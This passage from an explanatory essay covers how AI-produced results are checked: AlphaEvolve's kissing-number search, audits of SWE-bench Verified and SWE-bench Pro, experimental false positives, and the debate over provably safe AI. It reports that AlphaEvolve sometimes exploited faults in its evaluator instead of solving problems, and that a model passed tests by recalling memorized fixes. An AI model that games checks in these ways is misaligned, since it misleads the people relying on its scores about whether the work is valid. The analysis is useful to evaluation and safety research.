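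One problem AlphaEvolve worked on was the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In eleven dimensions it found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. This proves that 593 balls fit but leaves open whether 594 would. In three dimensions, mathematicians have proved that 12 is the maximum, so a search that reaches 12 can stop. Without such a proof, researchers can tell when a search has beaten 592 but not when it has reached the maximum.

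A high score means little if the evaluator accepts invalid solutions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and found that it sometimes exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some of these faults came from testing a condition at only a few points. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the evaluator tests only whole numbers. The function x² − x passes because it is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number, but it is −1/4 at x = 1/2.

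The best score for a search may also differ from the goal. In a problem about how many cylinders can all touch one another, the obvious score is the number of touching cylinders. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which changes as two cylinders move closer, even before they touch.

Setting up one of these problems took up to a few hours on average, partly because most of them came from the literature and already concerned a definite quantity. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve, who were still working out their goal while the system was running and spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't stated and finding scores that led to valid solutions.

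Outside mathematics, the score may come from measurements or from a simulation. Google DeepMind reports that a scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, based on running it in real data centres. By contrast, Pushmeet Kohli of Google writes that AlphaEvolve showed the potential to stabilise power grids "in simulations". A controller that does well in simulation might still fail on a real grid if the simulation leaves out something important.

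### Tests that reject correct software

Programmers usually check software by running tests, each of which compares the program's behaviour in one situation with what they expect. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that AI developers long used to measure programming ability, takes its tests from real open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests, which it can't see.

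In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 tasks:

- 49 had tests that required details the description didn't mention;
- 26 had tests for extra features that the description didn't ask for;
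- 7 had other problems.

One of the 49 involved changing pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code. The programmer who originally made the change wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests required that name. A model that did the same job with a differently named function would fail.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited tasks, which were unusually hard for the model. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If none of the 82 could be solved from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent. That is only 2.7 points above the best reported score of 80.9 per cent, which would leave little room to measure real progress.

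Models can pass a faulty test if they have memorized the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's later release.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers judged that in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the tests covered so little that a model could pass with an incomplete repair.

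Yet models had scored as high as 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Those passes could reflect weak tests, memory or lucky guesses. A proof that the kernel accepts can also answer the wrong question, but it can't be incomplete in the way that a solution passing weak tests can.

### Experiments

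An experiment can have an exact success condition, such as a statistically significant result by a certain date. Meeting that condition is still only evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on what researchers chose to test. Suppose chemists test 1,000 compounds, 100 of which work. If the test passes 80 per cent of the compounds that work and 5 per cent of those that don't, 80 working compounds and 45 useless ones will pass.

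Suppose an AI system proposes 9,000 more compounds and none of them work. The same test passes another 450, so only 80 of the 575 compounds that pass work. A second independent test would cut the 495 false passes to about 25, but it would take time and money and would reject some compounds that work. With a proof checker, a million bad proofs don't make the next accepted proof any more likely to be wrong.

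Experiments can also measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a sign of a higher risk of death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. This error is the experimental counterpart of a misformalization, and finding it took a trial with over a thousand patients.

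### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to use formal proof, the strongest kind of check, on the results of powerful AI systems, including those that affect the physical world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people should require proof that such systems meet formal specifications. Finding the proofs might take an extremely capable AI, but people wouldn't have to trust it, because a small program like Lean's kernel could check the proofs.

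*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a general version with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

For example, engineers might ask an AI system to design a controller for a power grid. The specification could be that the grid's frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, except with a probability of at most one in a million per year. The world model would cover the generators, the power lines and how quickly demand can change. The engineers would accept a controller only if the AI also supplied a proof that it meets the specification.

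The main objection is that such a proof is about the model, and the controller will run a real grid. Suppose the proof limits the probability of failure to ε if the model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters is δ. Then all that the engineers can conclude is

probability of failure ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the limit is about one in a hundred. A better proof would reduce ε but hardly change the limit. A proof checker cannot estimate δ, because δ depends on how well the model matches the grid.

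A search for provably safe designs could make this worse. Like AlphaEvolve with a faulty evaluator, the AI might settle on a design that meets the specification only because of a mistake in the model. The AI wouldn't have to intend any harm, since such a design may be the easiest to prove safe.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the threats people most want to rule out are also the hardest to model. A proof that a new molecule won't harm anyone would need a detailed model of the human body and accurate data about the people exposed to it. He doubts that AI will soon provide either, because gathering the data is a physical task that better theorem proving doesn't make easier.

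Proponents reply that a world model can be useful without being exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, and the proof then has to hold for all of them. If the engineers don't know whether demand can rise by 3 or 5 per cent in a minute, they can require a controller that copes with any rise up to 10 per cent. Proponents also suggest monitoring the real system, so that a simpler and more cautious controller takes over if demand rises faster than the model allows.

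They can also point out that every method of checking safety relies on assumptions, and that a formal proof at least makes them explicit. The seL4 Foundation makes this argument about its own kernel: a complete list of assumptions leaves reviewers with a few small pieces to examine instead of many thousands of lines of code. (Elsewhere, the seL4 Foundation also warns that with mathematical proof "it is easy to get carried away".)

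The reply is convincing for power grids, where engineers have measured the equipment for decades and can add a safety margin, but much less so for biology or for an AI system's influence on people. Allowing for more possibilities makes the model less likely to be wrong but makes safety harder to prove. A model that allowed for everything a new organism might do in the wild would probably include some disasters, so safety could not be proved. A narrower model might allow a proof, but if the model were wrong, nobody could switch the organism to a more cautious mode.
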